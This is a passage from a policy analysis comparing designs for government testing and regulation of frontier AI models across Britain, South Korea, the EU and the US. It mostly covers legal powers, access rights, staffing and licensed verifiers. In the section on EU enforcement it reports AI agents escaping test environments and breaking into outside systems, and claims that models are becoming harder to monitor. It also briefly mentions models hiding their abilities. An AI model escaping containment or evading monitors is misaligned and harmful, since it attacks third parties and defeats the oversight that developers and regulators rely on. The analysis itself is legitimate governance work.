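That suggestion is relevant to Reynolds's fear because a developer might be more willing to accept British rules if Britain recognised tests carried out elsewhere and did not insist on repeating them. The Tony Blair Institute had proposed this in 2024 for countries that signed the Bletchley and Seoul declarations on AI safety. Recognising foreign tests would save companies time and reduce the number of governments with access to their most sensitive systems, but Britain would have to rely on tests that its own experts had not run.

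### South Korea's institute and ministry

South Korean law already provides for a testing institute and a separate enforcer. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The act allows the science minister to operate an AI safety institute and lists its tasks, which include analysing risks, researching evaluation methods and standards, and cooperating with other countries.

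Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and send the results to the science ministry. The ministry can demand information and inspect a company's premises if it suspects a breach of the act, and the minister can order the company to stop or correct the breach. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the ministry said it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

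The Korean case shows that a legislature can recognise an institute in law without giving it power over companies. It is a weaker test of the two-body design, because the minister who operates the institute also enforces the act, which makes testing and enforcement less separate than the British proposals intend. The fines are also small, so companies have little to lose from an unfavourable finding by the Korean institute. Even good cooperation there would not show that companies would be as open with AISI if its evidence could lead to a ban.

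### A regulator that depends on someone else's tests

The main weakness of the two-body design is that a regulator without its own testers has to trust the institute. If AISI reports that a model's safeguards fail, the regulator's officials may be unable to judge whether the test was sound, so their order would follow more or less automatically from AISI's result. The company would know this and might blame AISI for any delay to the model's release. It would then have much the same reason to withhold its least guarded models from AISI's testers as if AISI were the regulator.

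Legal challenges would make the problem worse. The Commons committee thinks companies should know the evidence behind a limit and have a right to challenge it. A developer that lost months of sales would probably ask a court to examine AISI's test in detail. According to CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards*, AISI publishes methods and findings on its open-source platform, Inspect, but it withholds some details of its tests so that nobody can game them, and it does not guarantee that its findings are accurate. Both precautions make sense for an adviser, but they would make it hard for a regulator to defend a ban. AISI's experts could also end up testifying against a company whose engineers they needed to work with the following month.

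The regulator could also make the opposite mistake and ignore the institute, much as American officials seem to have given little weight to CAISI's evaluations when they restricted Anthropic's models. The risk could be greater with two separate bodies, since CAISI belonged to the department that imposed the controls. Parliament could require the regulator to ask for AISI's advice before deciding on a high-risk model and to give reasons if it rejected the advice. This would also make clear to companies that the regulator makes the decision.

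Supporters reply that the regulator need not depend on AISI for all its evidence. The committee wants the regulator to be able to order independent verification, and under the joint paper's proposal, outside assessors would do much of the checking. The regulator's orders would then rest on the assessors' reports, and AISI would be responsible only for the quality of the method. This would protect AISI's relations with developers, but the regulator would have to make sure that private assessors did not go easy on companies that might hire them again.

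The regulator could also employ its own small technical team. The team would need to understand AISI's results, question them and know when to ask for another test, but it would not need to repeat all of AISI's work. The two bodies would compete for some of the same scarce experts, but a team that reviews tests can be much smaller than one that designs and runs them.

AISI's findings also have consequences already, since it passes what it learns to other parts of government and companies continue to cooperate. CEPA reports that AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed all of them before release. This is good evidence that companies value AISI's help when they can fix the problem in time. It is less reassuring about what a company would do if the fix would take six months and a competitor was about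 to launch.

Limits on how the regulator may use information could help with those harder cases. The Australian committee recommended barring regulators from basing penalties on certain information that companies must disclose about possible unauthorised activity, while still letting them investigate independently. A similar British rule could stop the regulator from fining a company over something its engineers had told AISI during a test, but allow it to delay the model if the danger was serious. Companies would have less to fear from being candid, though they would still have some reason to worry because a delay to a leading model could cost far more than a fine.

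## The case for putting testing inside the regulator

A regulator that relies on another body's tests may follow the results without understanding them, or disregard them. It could avoid both problems by employing the testers itself. The officials who decide whether a company may sell a model would then work with the people who tried to make it fail.

Supporters of this design think nobody can judge a test well from the report alone. Suppose testers get past a model's safeguards in six hours. The decision whether to delay the release depends on how skilled an attacker would need to be to repeat it, and on whether the developer's fix deals with the cause or only blocks that one attack. An official who works beside the testers can ask them and have them attack the repaired model the same week, while an official in a separate regulator has to send the question to an institute with its own priorities.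 Officials who have tested several models themselves are also more likely to notice an implausible claim in a company's safety report.

The other half of the argument is that companies can ignore findings from a body that has no power to enforce them. Developers have fixed many of the weaknesses that AISI reported, but they decided whether to do so and how quickly. If the testers' organisation can fine a company or take its model off the market, the company has to respond even when the fix is expensive. The same power helps testers get access to models, since the organisation can penalise a developer that refuses.

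The European Union has gone furthest in giving one body both jobs.

### What the EU AI Act allows

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission powers over companies that develop general-purpose AI models. The Commission's AI Office exercises these powers, while national authorities enforce the rules for most other AI systems. The strictest duties apply to developers of models with "systemic risk", the act's term for the most capable models, whose failures could cause large-scale harm. They must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

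The Commission's powers increase in severity, starting with Article 91, which lets it demand the documents the act requires a developer to keep and any other information it needs to check compliance.

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model when the documents are not enough to show whether the developer is complying, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the evaluation and can demand access to the model, including its source code.

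Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can require a developer to comply with its duties, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also require the developer to reduce a systemic risk when an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk. No AISI test result has a comparable effect in British law.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company that withholds information, denies access or disobeys an order. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph (2026) calculated in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. The Commission must hear the company before fining it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

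The AI Office can choose whether to evaluate a model, and a developer can release one without waiting for an evaluation, so these rules do not amount to a licensing system.

### Access like an employee's

The act mentions access through an API (the connection software uses to send requests to a model) and "further appropriate technical means and tools". A reluctant company could have read this wording as covering only the public version of its model.

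The Commission made this much more specific on 20 July 2026 in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, which took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can now ask for the model's weights, access to the computers that host it, the ability to inspect and alter the system's state while testers interact with it, and every level of access that the company gives its own employees. It can also make the company switch off any logging of what the testers do, and the company must not impose limits that materially impede the evaluation.

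This covers most of the list that AISI drew up from its voluntary tests. Testers who hold the weights can fine-tune the model, and employee-level access should include a version that does not refuse requests, if the company's staff have one. The main omission is regular conversations with the company's engineers, which the regulation does not list among the forms of access, although the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with a developer about its internal tests and safeguards.

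The regulation also gives the Commission a way to defend a disputed decision without publishing the test. A company that receives preliminary findings has at least 21 days to reply. It can name outside lawyers and technical experts, who may read the Commission's case file without redactions if they accept strict confidentiality terms. The company's own staff see a redacted version. The Commission can still withhold some documents, including internal ones, so a company might argue that it never saw how the testers reached their result.

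It is much less clear whether the Commission can test a model before its release. The act generally exempts testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think it does not apply to unreleased models at all. But a Commission official said in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but would apply them if a model escaped its test environment and affected the EU market. Arguably, developers of the most capable models must also assess the risks that arise during development, whether or not anything escapes.

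The July regulation lets the Commission act urgently to keep a model off the market if there is a risk of serious damage and the company appears to have broken the act. So the Commission may be able to block a model that it had no clear right to test, whereas AISI can test models but can't block them.

### The first four months of enforcement

Developers have had duties under these rules since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. It did not delay enforcement against model developers, which began on time, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

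During the year without enforcement, AI Office staff held technical compliance dialogues with the companies about risk assessments. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission called these dialogues its "first tool of choice" and expected to intensify them after August. It would use its formal powers only in cases the dialogues did not settle. Much of the EU's supervision therefore resembles AISI's work with companies, except that both sides know the Commission can use those powers if a dialogue fails.

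The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* described two sets. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and asked about model security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data.

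The summer's security incidents gave the Office a more serious case. In July, an agent running on two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude model had attacked three organisations during security tests. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, a testing partner had set up the environment wrongly, which left Claude connected to the real internet.

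In October the AI Office asked Anthropic and OpenAI about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Both replied. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had "sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

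By early December, the Commission had publicly used only the mildest of its three powers, and had not announced an evaluation under Article 92, an order to restrict a model or a fine. A regulator without testers could have sent the same letters, so the EU's record does not yet show whether in-house testing leads to better decisions. It does show that a regulator can get written answers about a dangerous failure from the two companies involved, whereas the British Prime Minister could only ask developers to be transparent.

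Some critics want the Commission to go further. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. In November several research and campaign groups wrote to EU leaders asking for full use of the powers, up to fines and removal from the market. The signatories, who included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, also pointed out that the act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to be able to check those declarations, including evaluation results and the amount of computing power used, according to Uuk's (2026) summary of the letter in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

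The Commission has started to build that ability. In September it was working on secure environments for testing the most advanced models itself, and discussing them with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, as Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

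### The Code of Practice and the scientific panel

The act states its duties broadly, so the AI Office needs a more detailed document to check companies against, and it has one in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The code sets out how a developer can meet its duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show compliance in some other way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed. X accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

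Signing the code is voluntary but has legal consequences. The Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. It has also told companies that signatories will be trusted more, while others can expect more requests for information. A company that signs makes specific commitments, and the AI Office's testers can check whether its models meet them.

The scientific panel brings in expertise from outside the Commission. Its members, most of them academics, serve in a personal capacity for renewable 24-month terms that began in June 2026. They include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The panel can formally alert the AI Office to a systemic risk, and such an alert is one of the grounds for evaluating a model. It can also ask the Commission to demand information the panel needs, and the Commission can appoint panel members as evaluators without an open call.

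So far the AI Act's scientific panel has mainly advised. After a special meeting on 9 October about the incidents, its members supplied questions for the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. At the second regular meeting, on 23 November, they planned work on evaluations and on several kinds of risk, including cyberattacks and loss of control.

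The panel gives the EU some of the separation that supporters of a two-body design want. Scientists who do not work for the regulator can send alerts to the AI Office, which then cannot easily claim that nobody warned it. But the panel cannot order anything, and the Commission decides whether to act on an alert.

### Proposals for Britain and the United States

The campaign group ControlAI wants Britain to go further than the EU and require a licence before training begins. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes turning AISI into an independent regulator that issues three kinds of licence. Developers would need one to train a model with more than 10^25 computing operations, and would have to present plans for reducing the model's risks and shutting it down. Cloud companies and data centres above a certain size would need another, and would have to track their hardware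 and check who their customers are. The third would cover applications built on a licensed model, and the regulator would approve these automatically if they did not make the model significantly more capable.

The regulator could also enforce bans on models below the computing threshold. ControlAI would prohibit AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, that escapes its test environment, or that develops other AI systems. A new AI Security Board would set the limits and could order a model to be shut down.

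ControlAI's paper overstates the case by presenting this as something the government had already promised. Ministers had promised to put AISI on a statutory footing, but not to let it issue licences. The ban on AI that improves other AI would also be hard to apply because developers now use models to write much of their own code. The regulator would have to decide how much human involvement is enough.

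ControlAI published an American version under the same title. It would take the US institute out of the Commerce Department and make it an independent agency. Commissioners from both parties, confirmed by the Senate for staggered terms, would run it, as at the Securities and Exchange Commission. Fees from AI companies would help pay for it, as industry fees do for the Food and Drug Administration. ControlAI acknowledged that moving the institute had drawbacks as well as benefits, and said Congress might leave it where it was. It advised against placing the institute in the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies, because legal restrictions would make it hard for testers there to deal with American companies.

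ControlAI has since drafted a British bill that relies more on prohibition than on licensing. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would make it a crime to develop an AI system that could seriously damage national security by overpowering or evading the armed forces, the government, the police or the intelligence services. Individuals could face life in prison, and companies could face a fine of £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

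Most of the powers would go to the Home Secretary. Inspectors could enter a company's premises, require access to any AI system and test it without the company watching or keeping a record. The Home Secretary could suspend an activity that appeared to break the law. If a system's dangerous abilities were approaching a level that threatened national security, the Home Secretary could order the company to stop work on it for up to six months at a time, even if the company had done nothing wrong.

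The bill does not name AISI. The Home Secretary could delegate enforcement to a public authority, possibly AISI, or engage AISI's staff to run the tests. Either way, the testers' work could become evidence in a criminal case. The bill would require developers to take precautions against "material" improvements in skills such as hacking and manipulating people, and regulations could specify which evaluation results count as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, of such an improvement. Companies might well hesitate to help testers on those terms. The bill includes a scheme to reduce this reluctance, which would protect companies that report accidental results if they had taken the required precautions.

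Its reach would also be limited, because the offences apply only to activity in the United Kingdom. A company that trained its models entirely in the United States would commit no offence unless people in Britain were directing the work. Google DeepMind, which has many of its researchers in London, would be much more exposed than OpenAI or Anthropic.

In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a single AI regulator. That regulator would also need technical advice on frontier models, from its own testers or from AISI.

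In the United States, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and bar companies from deploying the most advanced models unless they took part, with penalties of at least $1 million a day. The department already runs the national laboratories that work on nuclear weapons, so it has staff who can judge whether a model's answers about such weapons are dangerous. The bill would give government testers the compulsory access that CAISI lacks, without relying on export controls and other emergency powers.

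The Tony Blair Institute once favoured combining testing and regulation too. In 2023, before AISI existed, it proposed a national laboratory called Sentinel to study and test advanced AI and provide the technical knowledge for a British regulator and later an international one. It reasoned that nobody yet knew how to control advanced AI, so regulators would have to work unusually closely with researchers. It had changed its mind by the 2024 joint paper, when AISI was already testing models by agreement.

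### Defending its own past decisions

A regulator that tests a model and approves it for sale has a reason to resist later evidence that the model is dangerous. Suppose its testers clear a model in March, and in September an outside researcher finds that it can help someone attack a power grid. To acknowledge the danger, the regulator would have to admit that its test missed it. Officials may be slow to reopen the case, or may describe the problem as an unforeseeable new use. An institute that had no part in the original decision would have less reason to hesitate.

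The US and Britain both let their aviation regulators employ technical experts and certify aircraft, but they keep air crash investigators separate from those regulators. In 1974 the US Congress made the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, independent of the Department of Transportation because the department's own rules or decisions might have contributed to a crash.

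The objection applies more strongly to ControlAI's licences than to the EU's system. A regulator that issued a licence would have to explain why it gave its approval. The AI Office does not approve models before release, so it has fewer decisions to defend. The EU system comes closest to approval when a developer offers to reduce a risk and the Commission makes the promise binding and declares that it has no further grounds for action. The July regulation allows but does not require the Commission to reopen a case if the company breaks its promise or supplied misleading information, or if the risks change significantly.

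Outsiders can reduce the problem. The EU's scientific panel can send an alert about a model even if the AI Office has already examined it. When the Commission chooses an outside expert, it must consider whether that person has evaluated models for it before. A British regulator with its own testers could go further by having a separate body investigate serious incidents, as in aviation.

### Hiring enough testers

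Europe's staffing figures make this the more pressing objection. In July 2026 the AI Office had 145 staff, but only 38 worked in its AI safety team and 34 in its regulation and compliance team, a Commission official told Soares. Together, those two teams are smaller than AISI's technical staff. The Commission has proposed 38 more enforcement posts at the AI Office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Pour Demain, a think tank that also signed the November letter, recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

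Appointing outside experts helps less than it might, because few people can evaluate a frontier model and many of them gained their experience working for the developers. The July regulation requires the Commission to consider any contract an expert has had with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify the expert, but it gives a company grounds to object. The Commission may therefore have to choose between an expert who knows the models well and one who is clearly independent.

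A regulator needs fewer testers if companies do most of the testing and its staff check the results. The Food and Drug Administration mostly works this way, reviewing trials that drug companies have paid for. Similarly, Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office test a model for compliance only when documents don't show whether it complies. But officials need enough practical experience to see when a company's tests were too easy, and they are unlikely to keep that experience if they rarely test anything themselves.

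The order in which a government sets up legal powers and testing staff also matters. The EU passed the legal powers first and is now looking for testers. Britain's AISI already has staff and working methods, so giving it a regulator's powers would avoid much of the recruitment problem, though some of its researchers might leave if their work came to include preparing evidence for court.

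## The case for licensed private testers under government supervision

Few people can test a frontier model well, and governments struggle to match what AI companies pay them. A fourth design leaves most of the testing to private organisations. The law requires developers to hire an outside assessor, and the government licenses assessors, sets minimum standards for their work and can withdraw a licence. Financial auditing works similarly, in that a listed company must hire an independent auditor and a public body inspects the audit firms.

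Some of the British proposals also use private assessors, but as a supplement to AISI or to a regulator's own staff. Under the licensing model, officials mainly assess the private testers instead of testing AI systems themselves.

### Why use private testers

Fathom, an American nonprofit, developed this approach and promotes it to lawmakers. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law can, so the law should set the goal and competing verifiers should work out how to test whether a company meets it. In a July press release, Fathom (2026) welcomed a bill that would let verifiers improve their methods and let the government revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved unreliable. A verifier that found a better way to detect an AI model hiding its abilities could start using it without waiting for officials to amend a regulation.

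Private testers could also draw on more money than CAISI, because they can charge clients enough to pay salaries that a government department can't match. At first this would mostly move experts between employers, since the testers would recruit from the same small group as AISI, CAISI and the developers. But over several years, steady demand for assessments should lead more people to train for the work.

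The third argument is that a government that doesn't run the tests can judge them more fairly, because it has no results of its own to defend. Withdrawing a licence could still mean admitting that it was a mistake to grant it.

### Three tiers of developer

The most detailed proposal of this kind is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican who also sponsored the bill to write CAISI into law, introduced the act on 23 July with Lori Trahan, a Democrat. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists four co-sponsors, two from each party.

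The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the level at which ControlAI would require a British licence. The duties it imposes grow with the size of the company, which officials would measure by revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
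| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Retain a licensed verifier |

Perhaps five companies would reach the top tier. A company must meet both the revenue and the spending thresholds, so a start-up that spent $20 billion but had no revenue would stay in the lowest tier, with no outside check on its models. The official in charge could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

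### The annual audit and the licensed verifier

The bill requires two kinds of outside check. One is an annual audit of whether a company followed its own safety framework, the document that explains how it measures and reduces catastrophic risks. If the framework calls for a hacking test before each release, the auditor checks that the company ran one. The auditor does not have to judge whether the test was hard enough, and does not need a licence.

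The licensed verifier, which the FRONTIER Act calls an independent verification organization, has the harder job of judging whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. The safeguards are adequate if they ensure that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. For example, a model could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack without human direction.

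Under the American bill, officials would set minimum requirements and approve each verifier's methods, but the verifier would decide whether a particular model's benefits justified its dangers. The Commons committee in Britain wanted ministers to make that kind of judgement. Two verifiers could disagree about the same model, and the developer would choose which one to hire.

Verifiers would have strong access rights. A developer would have to provide unredacted records, systems, staff and any other information reasonably necessary for the assessment, or face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. Access to staff includes conversations with engineers, which AISI values and the EU's July regulation does not list. The bill doesn't mention a version of the model without safeguards or the right to fine-tune it, so a verifier might have to argue that its assessment needed them. A company could impose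 narrow rules to protect its secrets, but the verifier's report would have to describe any serious limit on access.

The verifier would report at least every six months, and more often if it thought the risks required it. Each report would go to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer would then have 14 days to say what it would change, and the verifier would have another seven days to say whether it thought that was enough. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

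If a verifier decided that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have to report this within seven days. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could use the bill's emergency powers to suspend the model.

These checks would also cover models that a company used only internally, which matters because models caused trouble during testing over the summer. But companies would not need the verifier's approval to release a model, so a company that launched one every two months could release two or three between regular reports.

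A developer could also reject the verifier's advice. The bill would penalise a company that failed to hire a verifier, refused access or did not respond to a report, but not one that declined to make a recommended change. The government could require such changes by regulation. Fathom, which otherwise praised the bill, wanted the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe was imminent.

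### Who would license the verifiers

The first version of the plan, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, would have made CAISI the authority that licensed verifiers. Obernolte and Trahan released it as a discussion draft in June 2026. It would have established CAISI in law and authorised $100 million a year for three years, after which CAISI's legal basis would have expired unless Congress renewed it. CAISI would have reviewed verifiers' reports, referred violations to the Attorney General and suspended verifiers that broke the rules. It could have charged verifiers and large developers fees to cover the cost.

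The June draft would have had CAISI partner with companies on a voluntary basis while also supervising the assessors they were required to use. It tried to protect the partnership by barring any government from regulating companies on the basis of information they had shared with CAISI. It isn't clear how this bar would have worked once CAISI was also reviewing compulsory audits and referring companies for prosecution or fines.

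The FRONTIER Act avoids the problem by leaving CAISI out. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Commerce Secretary, would write the rules and license the verifiers. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the sponsors split the draft into separate bills because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. One of those bills covers CAISI's legal status, and another covers the licensing system.

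The FRONTIER Act does not mention CAISI. CAISI would keep its current work, and companies would have less reason to see it as an enforcer. But the Under Secretary would have to decide whether an applicant's tests could detect a dangerous model, and would need people who understood such tests. The bill authorises no budget for this, and the fees it allows would cover only the cost of registering large developers.

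CAISI is the obvious place to find that expertise, as it belongs to the same department. It could review verifiers' methods and, under its voluntary agreements, test some of the same models to see whether a verifier had missed something. The bill does not require the Under Secretary to ask for its help. If the Under Secretary doubted a verifier's findings, the bill's remedy would be to order another private assessment.

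The system would also take time to start. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after the bill became law to write the licensing rules. The largest developers would have up to a year to hire a verifier, counted from the day the first verifier able to take on a client received its licence. Their duty might therefore begin 18 months or more after enactment. The bill sets no deadline for granting the first licence, so if no organisation qualified, the duty would never begin.

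### Paid by the company it checks

The main objection is that verifiers would depend on the companies they assess for income. Suppose a verifier earns half its income from one developer and finds that the developer's newest model needs three more months of work on its safeguards. The developer can hire a different verifier next year. With only about five companies obliged to buy the service, losing one could ruin a verifier. Competition, which Fathom expects to improve testing methods, could also reward whichever verifier was easiest to satisfy.

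Aircraft certification shows how delegated safety checks can fail. The Federal Aviation Administration has long allowed manufacturers' own employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf. Boeing used this system for the 737 MAX, which had new software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a sensor activated MCAS and two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

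*The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, a 2020 report by the House transportation committee, found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS and had called the result catastrophic. Four Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this and did not tell the agency. During development, Boeing also more than quadrupled how far MCAS could move the aircraft's tail surface, and key FAA certification staff did not know. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the authorised employees who responded had perceived potential undue pressure.

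An AI verifier under the House bill would be more independent than those employees, because it would be a separate organisation whose staff would not depend on the developer for promotion. Applicants for a licence would have to demonstrate their independence from the AI industry, disclose their funding sources, and check their own staff and leaders for conflicts of interest. The official who signed each report would have to certify that the organisation had no conflicts of interest.

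The bill has more specific conflict-of-interest rules for the annual auditor than for licensed verifiers, even though the auditor has the easier job. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The bill does not state either rule for licensed verifiers, although the Under Secretary could include both in the regulations on conflicts of interest.

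The bill also deals with the flow of information, which failed at Boeing. Because a verifier's report would reach the government and the company at the same time, the company could not have an unwelcome finding removed first. A change as large as the one to MCAS would require a new report within seven days if it undermined an earlier finding. The verifier might not learn of the change, however. The developer must answer the verifier's requests, but the section on verifiers doesn't require the developer to volunteer every internal modification.

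The strongest safeguard is the threat to the licence. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would have to revoke it in any of these cases:

- the verifier's plan for testing was materially misleading or inaccurate;
- it departed from the plan in a way that seriously weakened its work;
- a change in its circumstances compromised its independence from the AI industry;
- its methods had become obsolete;
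- it failed to meet its other duties under the section;
- models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards.

A verifier could keep its licence in the last case if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer did not make. The risk of losing its licence gives a verifier a reason to be strict that a Boeing employee did not have, since approving a weak model could end its business with every client. The exception also gives it a reason to list every weakness it can think of, which could bury the important ones.

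Lawsuits would add little pressure on verifiers to be careful, because the bill would make them immune from claims over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, except where their willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Few organisations might accept the work without this protection, since one disaster could cost a verifier far more than it would ever earn. But a careless verifier would then have little to lose except its licence, and the government might not discover the carelessness until something had gone badly wrong.

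The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether there were enough verifiers and how independent they were. Those reports could show a problem developing across the whole market, but developers would still pick their own verifiers. Congress could go further by having the Under Secretary assign verifiers to companies and pay the verifiers from a fee on developers.

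After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress let the FAA keep delegating certification work to manufacturers' employees, but a December 2020 law required the agency to approve each of those employees and prohibited managers from interfering with them. Lawmakers evidently thought the FAA could not do all the work itself, which is also the main argument for private AI verifiers. But the FAA had decades of experience certifying aircraft before it delegated so much of the work, while the new Under Secretary would supervise private AI testers without having done any testing.

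### The White House Accord

American companies have already agreed to a voluntary version of outside assessment. In September 2026, Elon Musk and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that the accord focused largely on voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by auditors inside and outside the companies.

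The accord allows for future regulation and, like the FRONTIER Act, relies on private assessors, but no law backs it. The government does not license the auditors, and a company could dismiss one after a critical report without breaking any statute. The accord could still complement the Act, because a year of voluntary audits would give firms practice and show officials which methods worked. It could also conflict with the Act if the companies argued that the accord had made a law unnecessary.

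OpenAI and Anthropic have been less definite about the government's role in testing. Many AI leaders said in the autumn that governments could be crucial in supervising the technology, but AP found it unclear what role they meant or how much oversight they would accept. The accord that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both signed is a commitment to outside auditors, not to a government right to test models or a licensing system for testers. Anthropic's recent redactions to an evaluator's published evidence suggest that control over the results could be as contentious as the choice of tester.

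Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told AP that oversight was getting harder as models became more powerful. Her institute supports compulsory audits for all frontier developers, while the FRONTIER Act exempts the lowest tier from outside checks.

### After the November elections

The FRONTIER Act has not become law and is unlikely to pass in its original form. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in November and a vote by the full House in December. Democrats then won both chambers of Congress. Trahan published an outline of a revised bill on 19 November but had not published the text a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026).

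The main dispute is how far the bill should override state laws. Trahan now wants to let states keep stricter rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted her changes. Her new version would also require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. A verifier would have to examine how a company develops its models as well as the models themselves.

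Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January must be reintroduced in the next one.

Outside assessment may be more likely than most other ideas to become law. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, told Saxena that large developers and safety advocates both supported third-party auditing. But any new law would normally need President Trump's signature, and he has encouraged the companies to police themselves. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects the new Democratic majorities to push for legislation on frontier models, but thinks divided government makes its scope and timing uncertain.

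## Whether companies will keep giving access without a legal duty

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest American developers to open their records and systems to a verifier. No comparable law gives AISI access, and it has depended on companies' consent since 2023, so its history is the best available evidence on whether companies will keep consenting.

### From Bletchley to July 2026

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, developers agreed to submit new models to AISI before release. AISI had begun pre-deployment testing by early February 2024, according to its own list of progress reports.

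Some companies did not keep to the agreement. In May 2024, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), a report by MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, found that AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before release. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the committee wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused access and publish the developer's justification. The Ada Lovelace Institute reported that year that three of the four major developers had not given this access.

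Access then improved. Hersey reported that AISI had tested 16 models by November 2024, and officials said that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had come forward because the institute was "world leading". Over the next five weeks, AISI and its American counterpart published joint pre-deployment evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The total of 16 excludes models that companies withheld, so it does not show what share of new models AISI received.

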